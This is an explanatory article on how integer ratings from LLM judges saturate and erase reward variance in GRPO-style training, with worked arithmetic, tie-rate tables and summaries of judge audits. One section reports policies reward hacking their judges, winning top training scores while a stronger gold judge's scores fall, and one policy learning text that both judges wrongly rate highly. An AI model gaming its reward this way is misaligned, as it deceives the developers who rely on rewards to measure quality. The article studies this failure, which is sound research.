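# Score Saturation and Vanishing Reward Variance When Language Models Are Trained on Integer Ratings

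## How integer ratings become training rewards

Most chatbots undergo reinforcement learning late in their training. The model answers many prompts, a separate procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. For many prompts, the reward comes from a second language model that rates each answer with a whole number, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. These scales have few steps and a fixed maximum. When most answers receive the top rating or the one just below it, which researchers call saturation, the ratings no longer distinguish good answers from better ones, and several popular training algorithms can learn only from differences between ratings.

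The model being trained is called the policy. An answer sampled from it during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group, often of eight. The large language model (LLM) that assesses them is called the LLM judge. A score the judge gives an answer without comparing it to others is called a pointwise rating.

### Where no program can check the answer

Training on mathematics and code rarely requires a judge, because a program can check the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical setup. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the policy's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For a coding problem, it runs the submitted code against test cases. No program can verify that a letter of condolence is tactful or that an explanation suits a beginner, so for open-ended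 conversation *Olmo 3* used an LLM judge, Qwen3 32B, whose quality score between 0 and 1 served as the reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes the same substitution in work on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), where a judge replaces the checking program and converts a fuzzy preference into a single number.

The prompts are short. In a representative one from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge plays an expert evaluator who rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and must write some reasoning before giving the integer. A judge could instead compare answers two at a time, but this takes more computation. A group of eight answers needs eight ratings, while comparing every pair takes 28 judgments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training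 with a comparing judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

### One step of GRPO

The algorithm that usually receives these ratings is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In one step the policy writes G answers to the same prompt, and the judge rates each of them, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout:

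$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage determines whether training raises or lowers its probability, and how strongly. Suppose a judge gives eight rollouts the ratings 9, 8, 8, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3. The mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean add up to 32, so the variance is 32/8 = 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

| Rating | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
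|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating minus mean | +3 | +2 | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Advantage | +1.5 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The algorithm then updates the model, assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) the advantage of its rollout. The update raises the probability of tokens in the first three rollouts, lowers it for tokens in the last four, and pushes tokens in the rollout with a 6 in neither direction. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability more than a set fraction from its value when the policy generated the rollout. DeepSeek's version also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

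The advantages don't depend on the absolute level of the ratings. Adding a point to all eight ratings or dividing them all by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. The rollout rated 6 has an advantage of zero in this group, but it would have an advantage of +2.65 alongside seven rollouts rated 3. If all eight rollouts get a 9, every numerator is zero and the ratings contribute nothing to the policy update.

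Some recipes don't divide by the standard deviation. The Olmo team only subtracted the group mean, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts that are far too easy or far too hard. If the ratings are first divided by ten, this method would give the group in the table advantages from +0.3 to −0.3.

### What a learned baseline does differently

DeepSeek chose the group mean as the baseline largely to save memory and computation. The older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict future reward. It derives the advantages from the difference between the reward and this prediction, which is called a learned baseline.

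The two designs behave differently when scores are equal. Suppose all eight rollouts get a 9 and the network had predicted 8.2. Each rollout then has an advantage of about +0.8, so training makes all eight more probable and other possible answers less probable. The network also makes a new prediction at every token, based on the text so far, so rollouts with the same rating can have somewhat different advantages. These differences come from the network's predictions, so they don't rank the eight by quality. As the network learns to predict 9 everywhere, the advantages also shrink towards zero. A learned baseline therefore delays the loss of signal but cannot recover quality differences that are missing from the ratings.

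### From the first direct ratings to current recipes

Direct ratings entered training as a way to avoid using a reward model, a separate network that learns from preference data and then scores answers during reinforcement learning. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a reward model goes stale because it learned from the early policy's answers, and the policy soon writes different ones. They removed the reward model and had an off-the-shelf model, PaLM 2 XS, rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. Their prompt for summaries defined only the ends of the scale, with 1 for an awful summary and 10 for a perfect one, and left PaLM 2 XS to distinguish a 7 from an 8.

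Human annotators preferred summaries from the model trained with this method to those from the model before reinforcement learning 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained through a reward model built on the same small judge's preferences. Correcting for summary length lowered these figures to 65% and 59%. On helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model, annotators preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

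This early experiment was better protected against ties than many that followed. Lee and colleagues averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, rather than using the single integer the judge would have printed. They then rescaled the average to run from −1 to 1. They trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, and a learned baseline, so equal scores within a batch did not automatically reduce the training signal to zero.

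*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a five-point scale, with one model, Llama 2 70B, both writing the answers and judging them. The judging prompt adds up points, with one for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model wrote four answers per prompt and rated each three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average ratings became a training pair for DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from better-and-worse pairs. The ratings therefore selected training data and were not used as rewards. Ties still reduced the training data, because the procedure discarded any pair with equal scores. Scores had already clustered in the examples assembled to teach the model to judge, where so many had a score of 4 that the team discarded some of them.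 *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) kept the same five-point prompt.

Coarse ratings are still in use in 2026. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a GRPO baseline in which a fixed Qwen3-14B judge receives the prompt, the rollout and a reference answer and returns an integer score from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1. With only four rollouts per prompt, 500 training steps raised Qwen3-8B's average on six benchmarks from 65.9 to 69.2. Saturation therefore limits a method that does improve models, at least for a while. *RLAR* (2026) also pairs GRPO with a judge prompt that asks for a score from 0 to 10 against a reference answer, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) applies a 0 to 10 scale as an alternative to true-or-false verdicts. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses the 0 to 10 scale on tasks without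 checkable answers specifically to capture fine-grained quality, and its eleven steps are indeed finer than the right-or-wrong verdict of a mathematics checker.

Liu and colleagues had their judges choose an integer from 0 to 9 and, like Lee's group, used the probability-weighted average as the reward.

### Three ways to arrive at the top

A judge's rating is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provided a way to measure the gap between the two by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and training the policy against a separate proxy model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rises at first and then declines as the policy moves away from its starting point. Work on LLM judges has adopted this design. Researchers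 use a gold judge, a stronger judge whose ratings are not used as rewards, to check whether higher training rewards go with better answers.

The check is necessary because a training log full of 9s and 10s has at least three possible explanations, which require different responses.

Scores may saturate because the policy has improved until its answers deserve high marks. Lee and colleagues found a similar ceiling in their work on harmless dialogue. Many responses were equally safe, so human raters marked each one as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them. A tie between two such answers is correct, and a gold judge with the same standard would also score both high. Little is lost when training stalls here, and the obvious remedy is harder prompts. For its 7B reasoning model, the Olmo team sampled eight rollouts per prompt from the starting model before training and removed prompts with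 a pass rate above 62.5%.

**A lenient judge** may give high marks to answers of plainly unequal quality, and this can happen from the first training step, before the policy has changed. *Correct Is Not Enough (2026)* analyzes the limiting case for a reward that combines a judge's score with a measure of whether the answer leads to successful execution. If the judge's score is constant within a group, the combined reward ranks the rollouts exactly as execution alone would. A more discriminating gold judge would still find differences among those rollouts. The surplus of 4s that Yuan and colleagues encountered may be a mild example, because people had already ranked those human-written answers from better to worse.

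The policy may have found features that raise the score without improving the answer, which is called exploitation or reward hacking. Liu and colleagues produced reward hacking under controlled conditions. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate the ratings of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against the imitators. When the imitators gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from them, but the policies' scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell. Larger imitators delayed this decline, but none of the sizes tested, up to 14 billion parameters, prevented it.

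Leniency, genuine improvement and exploitation look much the same in the training log, where each shows a high average score and little spread within groups. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish them, since leniency can be visible before training begins, but genuine improvement and exploitation both appear as rising scores. One can also follow the other in a single run, as when Liu's policies improved by the gold judge's measure and then deteriorated. A lenient or stagnant judge may also lead to exploitation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) makes this point about self-rewarding models, where a judge that fails to improve along with the policy leads to saturated feedback and reward hacking.

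A gold judge can also give misleading scores, because it is a language model with its own weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues switched the training judges to ones that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising along with the training scores. They then read the Llama-3.1-8B policy's outputs and found that it had learned to produce text that both judges wrongly scored highly.

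## What theory says about tied and nearly tied scores

When all G rollouts in a group get the same rating c, the group mean is also c, and every numerator in the GRPO advantage formula is c − c = 0. The standard deviation is zero as well, so the formula as written gives 0/0, and implementations have to settle the case by convention. Some set the advantage to zero outright, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does. Others add a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same result:

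$$A_i = \frac{c - c}{0 + \varepsilon} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the parameter change that would make that rollout more probable, then sums the results over the group. If all the advantages are zero, the sum is zero. This holds whatever the shared score c is, so eight 10s and eight 2s both add nothing to the sum. *BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes the problem at the low end, where a policy that is still weak gets every answer in many groups wrong and learns nothing from them. If the recipe includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy, that penalty still applies to a tied group, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the answers.

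*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure advantage collapse and measures it as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically one millionth. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the average share ranged from 28% to 45% across six Qwen2.5 models. For one of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, every answer was wrong in 24.8% of groups and right in 15.2%.

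Across 245 training configurations, the collapse rate in the first 100 steps had a strong negative correlation (−0.785) with final accuracy, which makes it a useful warning sign. The correlation doesn't show how much collapse itself lowers accuracy, because the configurations also differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect accuracy in other ways.

### How often a group ties

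Suppose each rollout for a prompt gets the top mark with probability p. The policy samples the rollouts separately and a pointwise judge rates each one alone, so for a given prompt the ratings are independent. The chance that all G rollouts get the top mark is then p^G.

| Chance of the top mark | Groups of 4 tied at the top | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
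| 0.90 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Groups can also tie at a lower mark. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the full probability of a tie as p^G + (1 − p)^G. A ten-point scale needs one such term for each possible rating, but once p reaches 0.8, the terms other than p^G are negligible.

The training signal is lost mainly near the score ceiling. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the two-outcome formula to define a range of useful difficulty, and finds that at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers when the pass rate p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, that share falls quickly. Ellison and colleagues describe a prompt whose pass rate climbs from 0.55 to 0.92 during training. The expected share of tied groups of eight rises from about 1% to about 51%, so the signal weakens while the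 policy is still improving.

Ellison and colleagues prove that adding a rollout to a group always lowers the chance of a tie unless p is exactly 0 or 1. But close to the ceiling, at p = 0.99, doubling the group from 8 to 16 doubles the work of generating and judging answers and still leaves 85% of groups tied. The extra rollouts also don't separate the top-rated answers from one another. At p = 0.9, a group of 16 contains 14.4 top-rated answers on average, and all of them get the same advantage.

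The tie rate among pairs can be high even when few whole groups are tied. Suppose a judge gives a 10 in 50% of cases, a 9 in 40% and an 8 in 10%. Two rollouts then match with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 42%, but fewer than one in 200 groups of eight are completely tied. GRPO can still favour the 10s over the 9s in nearly every group, but it can't distinguish between rollouts that both scored 10.

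The table also assumes that p is the same for every prompt. In practice p varies, which makes more groups tie than the average suggests. Suppose 90% of all rollouts in a training set get the top mark. If p is 0.9 for each prompt, 43% of groups tie. If half the prompts have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0.8, the average is unchanged, but all the groups in the first half tie along with 17% of those in the second, for a total of 58%. In the most extreme case, every answer gets a 10 on 90% of the prompts and a 9 on the rest, so every group ties even though the average is still 0.9.

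This happens because the curve p^8 bends upwards, so easy prompts add more ties than hard ones remove. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives an exact version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. Apart from a small correction for group size, the expected variance within a group is m(1 − m) minus the variance of the success rate between prompts, where m is the average success rate. In the example with p = 1 and p = 0.8, that is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. Estimates of ties based only on a run's average score will therefore tend to be too low.

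### Nearly tied groups get full-strength updates

When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the signal does not fade gradually as scores converge. If seven rollouts are rated 10 and one is rated 9, the mean is 9.875, so the 10s are 0.125 above it and the 9 is 0.875 below. The variance is (7 × 0.125² + 0.875²)/8 = 0.109, and the standard deviation is 0.33. Dividing by it gives advantages of +0.38 for each 10 and −2.65 for the 9. If the lowest rollout is rated 1 instead of 9, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation all grow ninefold, so the advantages are the same.

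| Ratings | Standard deviation | Distances from the mean | Normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 10s, one 9 | 0.33 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Seven 10s, one 5 | 1.65 | +0.625 and −4.375 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Seven 10s, one 1 | 2.98 | +1.125 and −7.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| Eight 10s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, a single low score in an otherwise tied group of G gets an advantage of −√(G − 1), whatever the size of the gap. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 rather than G gives −2.47 for the low score and +0.35 for the others in a group of eight.) With two rollouts, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether they are one point apart or nine.

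He and colleagues derive a formula for the total strength of a group's update, measured as the sum of its squared advantages:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{G\sigma^2}{(\sigma + \varepsilon)^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The sum goes to zero as σ does, but it only starts to fall noticeably when σ is about as small as ε, and integer ratings never give a σ that small unless they all tie. If the ratings are divided by ten, the smallest σ an untied group of eight can have is 0.033. With ε at 0.0001, the sum is then 7.95 out of a possible 8. Changing a single rating from 9 to 10 can therefore take the sum from 7.95 to zero.

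Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* with a system that recommends films, books and music. Their policy answered requests from Reddit with lists of titles, and one version of the reward for a title was the share of human responders who had named it. On a request with 40 responders, a title named by one person could earn the same advantage as a title named by all 40. They prove that this kind of reward can amplify a single vote by a factor as large as the number of responders. On a scale from 1 to 10, which has nine steps, the corresponding maximum for a one-point difference is nine. Right-or-wrong rewards are much less prone to this amplification, because the standard deviation of eight such rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all eight are equal.

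It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, training Llama-3.2-3B with the averaged reward broke down after about 850 steps. But Qwen3.5-2B trained normally with the same reward when list length was controlled, and did as well as with their preferred right-or-wrong version. Dividing by the group's standard deviation even helped both versions at that model size. They conclude that their bound describes a worst case.

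The amplification matters most when small differences are unreliable. If all eight answers in a group deserve a 10 and the judge mistakenly gives a 9 five percent of the time, about 66% of groups will tie, which is the correct outcome. In another 28%, exactly one answer gets a 9. That answer receives an advantage of −2.65, so training makes it less likely. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the text, their effects cancel out over many groups and only make training noisier. If the judge makes more errors on short answers, for example, the effects add up and the policy learns to write longer ones.

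*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same argument by treating each reward as a true value plus random noise. When the true values are close together, most of the standard deviation comes from the noise, and dividing by it scales the noise up to the size of a real signal. Removing the division improved results with noisy rewards and made little difference on mathematics, where a program checks answers exactly. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the estimated update. At a fixed noise level, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

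Many recipes add small terms to the main reward, such as a bonus for concise answers, and like noise, these can determine the advantages when the main scores are tied. If all eight rollouts get a 10 and the bonus ranges from 0 to 0.01, the bonus is the only source of differences within the group, and normalization turns it into advantages of ordinary size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports training collapse from this mechanism in agents that attempt long tasks and rarely succeed. When all the attempts in a group failed, a tiny additional reward supplied most of the variance. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation made the same reward harmless. The same arithmetic applies when every attempt gets the top score.

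*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that several GRPO variants differ mainly in how they treat the standard deviation. Without division by the standard deviation, a one-point gap counts for a ninth as much as a nine-point gap, but the advantages in a completely tied group are still zero.

### What rescaling cannot do

The scores bunch up at the top of the scale, and stretching that part of it has strictly limited benefits.

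Let f be any function that turns an integer rating into a reward, such as a square, a logarithm or a hand-tuned lookup table. Two rollouts rated 10 both get the reward f(10), so no choice of f can separate them. Breaking the tie requires information that the integer doesn't contain, such as the probabilities the judge assigned to the other ratings, a second judgment or a direct comparison of the answers.

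Multiplying every rating by a positive number and adding a constant has almost no effect on normalized advantages, even in untied groups, because the mean and standard deviation change along with the ratings. The only difference is a minute effect of ε. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, multiplying the ratings by more than one makes every update stronger, including those based on noise.

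A nonlinear function can change the advantages only if a group contains at least three different ratings. With just two, such as 10 and 9, any increasing function has the same effect as a linear one. In a group of seven 10s and one 9, the advantages therefore stay at +0.38 for each 10 and −2.65 for the 9 under every rescaling that keeps 10 above 9. This is a serious limitation near saturation, where most untied groups contain only the top mark and the one below it.

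Changing the reward for a 9 can still affect training when a group's ratings are more varied. Suppose four rollouts get a 10, three get a 9 and one gets a 2. The normalized advantages are +0.54, +0.15 and −2.60, so training slightly encourages the 9s because the 2 pulls the mean below 9. If every 9 is replaced with a 6, the advantages become +0.90, −0.54 and −1.98, and training discourages the rollouts that were rated 9. This is an improvement only if those rollouts really are worse than the ones the judge rated 10.

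### A constant judge score inside a larger reward

The earlier point that a constant judge score adds no ranking to a combined reward comes from a lemma in *Correct Is Not Enough*, which concerns a system called TraceLift. There the policy writes only the reasoning for a problem, and a second, fixed model uses that reasoning to produce an answer, which a program checks. Let q be the probability that the fixed model succeeds with the reasoning and q₀ the probability that it succeeds without any. Half of the reward depends on success, and the other half is the judge's score s times the improvement q − q₀. The expected reward is therefore

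$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,s\,(q - q_0)$$

If the judge gives every rollout in the group the same score c, this becomes

$$0.5\,(1 + c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0$$

All the rollouts answer the same problem, so q₀ is the same for each of them and the last term disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor 0.5(1 + c) is positive and also the same for every rollout, so the expected rewards rank the rollouts exactly as q alone would. A judge that gives every rollout full marks and a judge that gives every rollout 0.3 are equally useless, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the difference in scale between them.

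The lemma explains a result with a prompted judge that gave the maximum score to 95.5% of logged samples. The paper extends the argument to scores that are nearly constant, and concludes that the reward then approaches a reward based on success alone. This conclusion holds only if the rollouts differ substantially in q, as the near-tie calculation shows. If the rollouts all help the fixed model equally, their expected rewards differ only because of small differences in the judge's scores, which normalization magnifies. If the reasoning doesn't help at all, so that q = q₀, the judge's score has no effect on the expected reward.

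### Low reward variance slows training

These results concern single groups, whereas *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how the spread of scores affects the speed of a whole training run. It distinguishes a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance is the variance of the model's scores over the answers that the current policy would write to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

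A model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance in its scores, for example if it scores three answers 9.01, 9.02 and 9.03 in the correct order.

Their main theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a chosen amount:

$$t \;\geq\; \frac{C}{\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{1/3}}$$

The average is over all training prompts, and C depends on the size of the desired gain, the strength of the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies to both the true reward and the training reward. Because of the cube root, the minimum time doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value. If a judge gives only 9s and 10s, the variance is 0.25 when the two are equally common and 0.0099 when 99% of answers get a 10, so the bound is about 2.9 times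 as high in the second case.

Training works by shifting probability from some answers to others. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, no small shift changes the average reward much, so the objective is flat around the current policy. Researchers already knew that the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of improvement, vanishes when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues add that the gradient can't recover quickly, because the higher derivatives vanish too.

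A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward. There is also one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but produces the gain quickly, because it scores one excellent answer clearly higher than the rest. Another theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, since a model can give well-separated scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. This applies directly to saturation, where a judge that gave a weak policy's answers a range of scores gives nearly all of a stronger policy's answers the same score.

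Razin and colleagues assume infinitely small training steps, exact gradients instead of estimates from a few rollouts, and rewards within fixed limits. The time bound covers ordinary language models that choose each token through a softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. The comparisons between reward models apply only to a much simpler policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer. The bound guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but progress can also be slow when variance is high.

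The theorem doesn't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which matters for integer ratings. If scores of 9.01, 9.02 and 9.03 are free of noise, the division restores the gaps between them to full size, but it can't separate three scores of 9. The tied scores would also count as errors under the paper's definition of accuracy if the answers differ in quality. A saturated integer judge therefore loses both the order of the answers and the distance between them, and normalization can recover only the distance.

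Experiments support the theory. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against several reward models and used a larger one, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares rollouts within a group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One of the reward models kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but moved its scores closer together, which lowered the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the team designed to have low variance.

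A second set of experiments showed that high variance alone was not enough. The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

The theorem assumes that each answer has one fixed score, so it doesn't cover judge noise. An LLM judge may give the same answer a 9 once and a 10 the next time. This randomness increases the spread of ratings within a group, but it doesn't speed up learning, because the exact gradient depends only on each answer's average rating. Conversely, if one answer gets a 10 in 95% of ratings and another in 85%, the two usually tie, but their averages differ, and training can pick up that difference over many groups.

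Razin and colleagues argue that multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't avoid the problem their theorem describes. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, but when the true gradient is close to zero, an estimate from a few rollouts may be mostly noise, and the scaling amplifies that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern of results.

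## Where judges' scores fall in practice

How often scores tie within a group depends on how judges use their scales in practice. Some researchers have audited judges by having them rate a fixed set of answers, which allows comparisons between judges or between judges and people. Others have logged the ratings a judge gave to a policy's rollouts during training. Only the logs show what happens to the scores once a policy starts learning from them, but a rising average may mean either that the answers improved or that the judge gives high ratings too easily.

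### Four judges, the same solutions

Research-level mathematics provides evidence that saturation depends on the judge as well as the answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models grade solutions to problems written by mathematicians. Each of the 70 problems in the core set has the expert's own solution and nine by language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Human reviewers checked these nine by hand, and four are correct and five wrong.

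The judges had to write an analysis and then give an integer score from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for a completely correct and rigorous solution and 1 or 2 for a largely incorrect one. An accurate judge would therefore have given a wide range of scores. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B gave mostly scores near 10, especially the larger model. Longer reasoning didn't prevent this, since Qwen3-235B wrote about 12,200 tokens per judgment, compared with 2,900 for GPT-OSS-120B.

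The ranking of solutions still had some use, even though the scores were bunched together. Each judge rated every solution 64 times, and the team ranked the solutions by average score.

| Judge | Where its scores fell | Correct solution outscores a wrong one | Top-ranked solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Heavily near 10 | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Near 10 | 65.8% | 61.3% |
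| GPT-OSS-120B | Across the scale | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Across the scale | 69.0% | 72.1% |

The third column counts a tie as half a success. The saturated judges were clearly worse at picking the best solution, but only slightly worse at ordering pairs. Averaging explains much of their success with pairs. If one solution gets a 10 in 60 of 64 ratings and another in 50, their averages differ even though a single rating of each would usually be a 10. A GRPO recipe that collects only one rating per rollout cannot average this way, so these figures probably overstate how well a judge would do in that setting.

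A wide spread of scores does not guarantee good judgment either. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's own solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems, compared with 67% for Qwen3-235B, whose scores were saturated. Son and colleagues attribute such failures to style, because the experts often wrote tersely and judges tend to reward long, conventionally formatted text. Razin and colleagues drew the same distinction between variance and accuracy.

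Each Qwen3 judge also scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the average for their problem, which a count of ties would not show. This can happen when most scores are near 10 and a few much lower ones pull the average down. GRPO raises the probability of every rollout that scores above its group's mean, so the same pattern during training would reinforce wrong solutions. The comparison with training is loose, because these solutions came from several models and one human, and the reviewers fixed the share of wrong ones in advance, whereas a GRPO group comes from a single policy.

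The team also tried two other prompts on the GPT-OSS judges, one with a 0 to 7 scale for grading proofs and one with a plain question about correctness. When ranked by their average score over 64 ratings, the solutions were in almost the same order under all three prompts, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Averaging 64 ratings gives a fine scale even when each rating is only a yes or no. The test left out the Qwen3 judges, so it doesn't show whether a different prompt would have spread their scores.

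### Scale length and agreement with people

The scale is the easiest part of a judge's prompt to change. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered tasks ranging from judging the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of summaries and chat answers.

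The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than disagreement between raters. A value of 1 means the raters agree on every item's score. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores than another.

| Scale | Average human score vs. average model score | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the model panel |
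|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Agreement between people and models was highest on the shortest scale and lowest on 0 to 10, the range many training recipes use. The model judges may not be the cause of this drop. On 0 to 10, the models agreed with one another slightly more than on the other scales, while the people agreed with one another slightly less. The drop was also much larger for the six men (from 0.839 on the shortest scale to 0.751) than for the six women (from 0.831 to 0.805), so it may largely reflect how a few annotators used the 0 to 10 scale.

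The ranking of the scales also varied between benchmarks. MT-Bench consists of open-ended chat questions, which makes it the closest of the six benchmarks to the prompts used in chatbot training. On MT-Bench, the 0 to 10 scale gave the best agreement (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100). For sentence similarity, 0 to 100 did best. Each benchmark had 25 items, too few for any of these differences to be reliable.

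More important for saturation, raters could use fractions on every scale. Someone rating from 0 to 5 could write 4.5 or 4.75, so the experiment varied the range of the scale but let raters choose how fine the steps were. A judge restricted to whole numbers has six possible scores from 0 to 5 and eleven from 0 to 10. The result therefore gives no reason to expect fewer ties on a short integer scale, which would probably produce more because it has fewer possible scores.

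In the benchmark, the model panel was less reliable on open-ended tasks, which are the ones that require a judge for training. On the 0 to 5 scale, its reliability was above 0.95 for toxicity and sentence similarity, but only 0.632 for MT-Bench and 0.573 for summaries. The human panel's reliability was about 0.9 or higher on both MT-Bench and summaries. Changing the scale also affected individual models' judgments more on MT-Bench than on toxicity. After Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common range, the agreement between a model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity and 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B's agreement was only 0.48.

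Yet the average gap between human and model scores on MT-Bench was just 8.5% of the scale, smaller than the 10.2% for sentence similarity, where the intraclass correlation was 0.905. A small average gap can occur with a low intraclass correlation when items differ little from one another. An error of 0.4 points on a five-point scale hardly matters if the items range from 0 to 5, but it can hide every difference among answers that all deserve between 4 and 5. A strong policy produces groups of similarly good answers, so a judge with a small average error may still be unable to rank its rollouts.

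### The same answer, rated 16 times

A one-point difference between two rollouts is useful only if the judge would tend to repeat it when rating them again. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) tested this with a setup close to actual training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 then rated every answer 16 times from 1 to 10, with random sampling switched on.

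For each prompt this gives 16 rankings of the same eight answers, and Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agree. Suppose there are m rankings of n answers. Adding up the ranks that each answer receives gives n totals, and S is the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their mean. Apart from a correction for ties,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,(n^3 - n)}$$

If all 16 rankings are identical, the best answer has a total of 16 × 1 = 16, the next has 32, and so on up to 128. The mean is 72, S is 10,752 and W is 1. If the rankings are random, the totals lie near 72 and W is close to 0.

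The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614, and a long tail of prompts had much lower values. The average rank correlation between pairs of rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or about 0.59 here. Two passes over the same eight answers would therefore agree on the broad order but often disagree about the order of neighbouring answers. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, but they did not derive this threshold from training runs.

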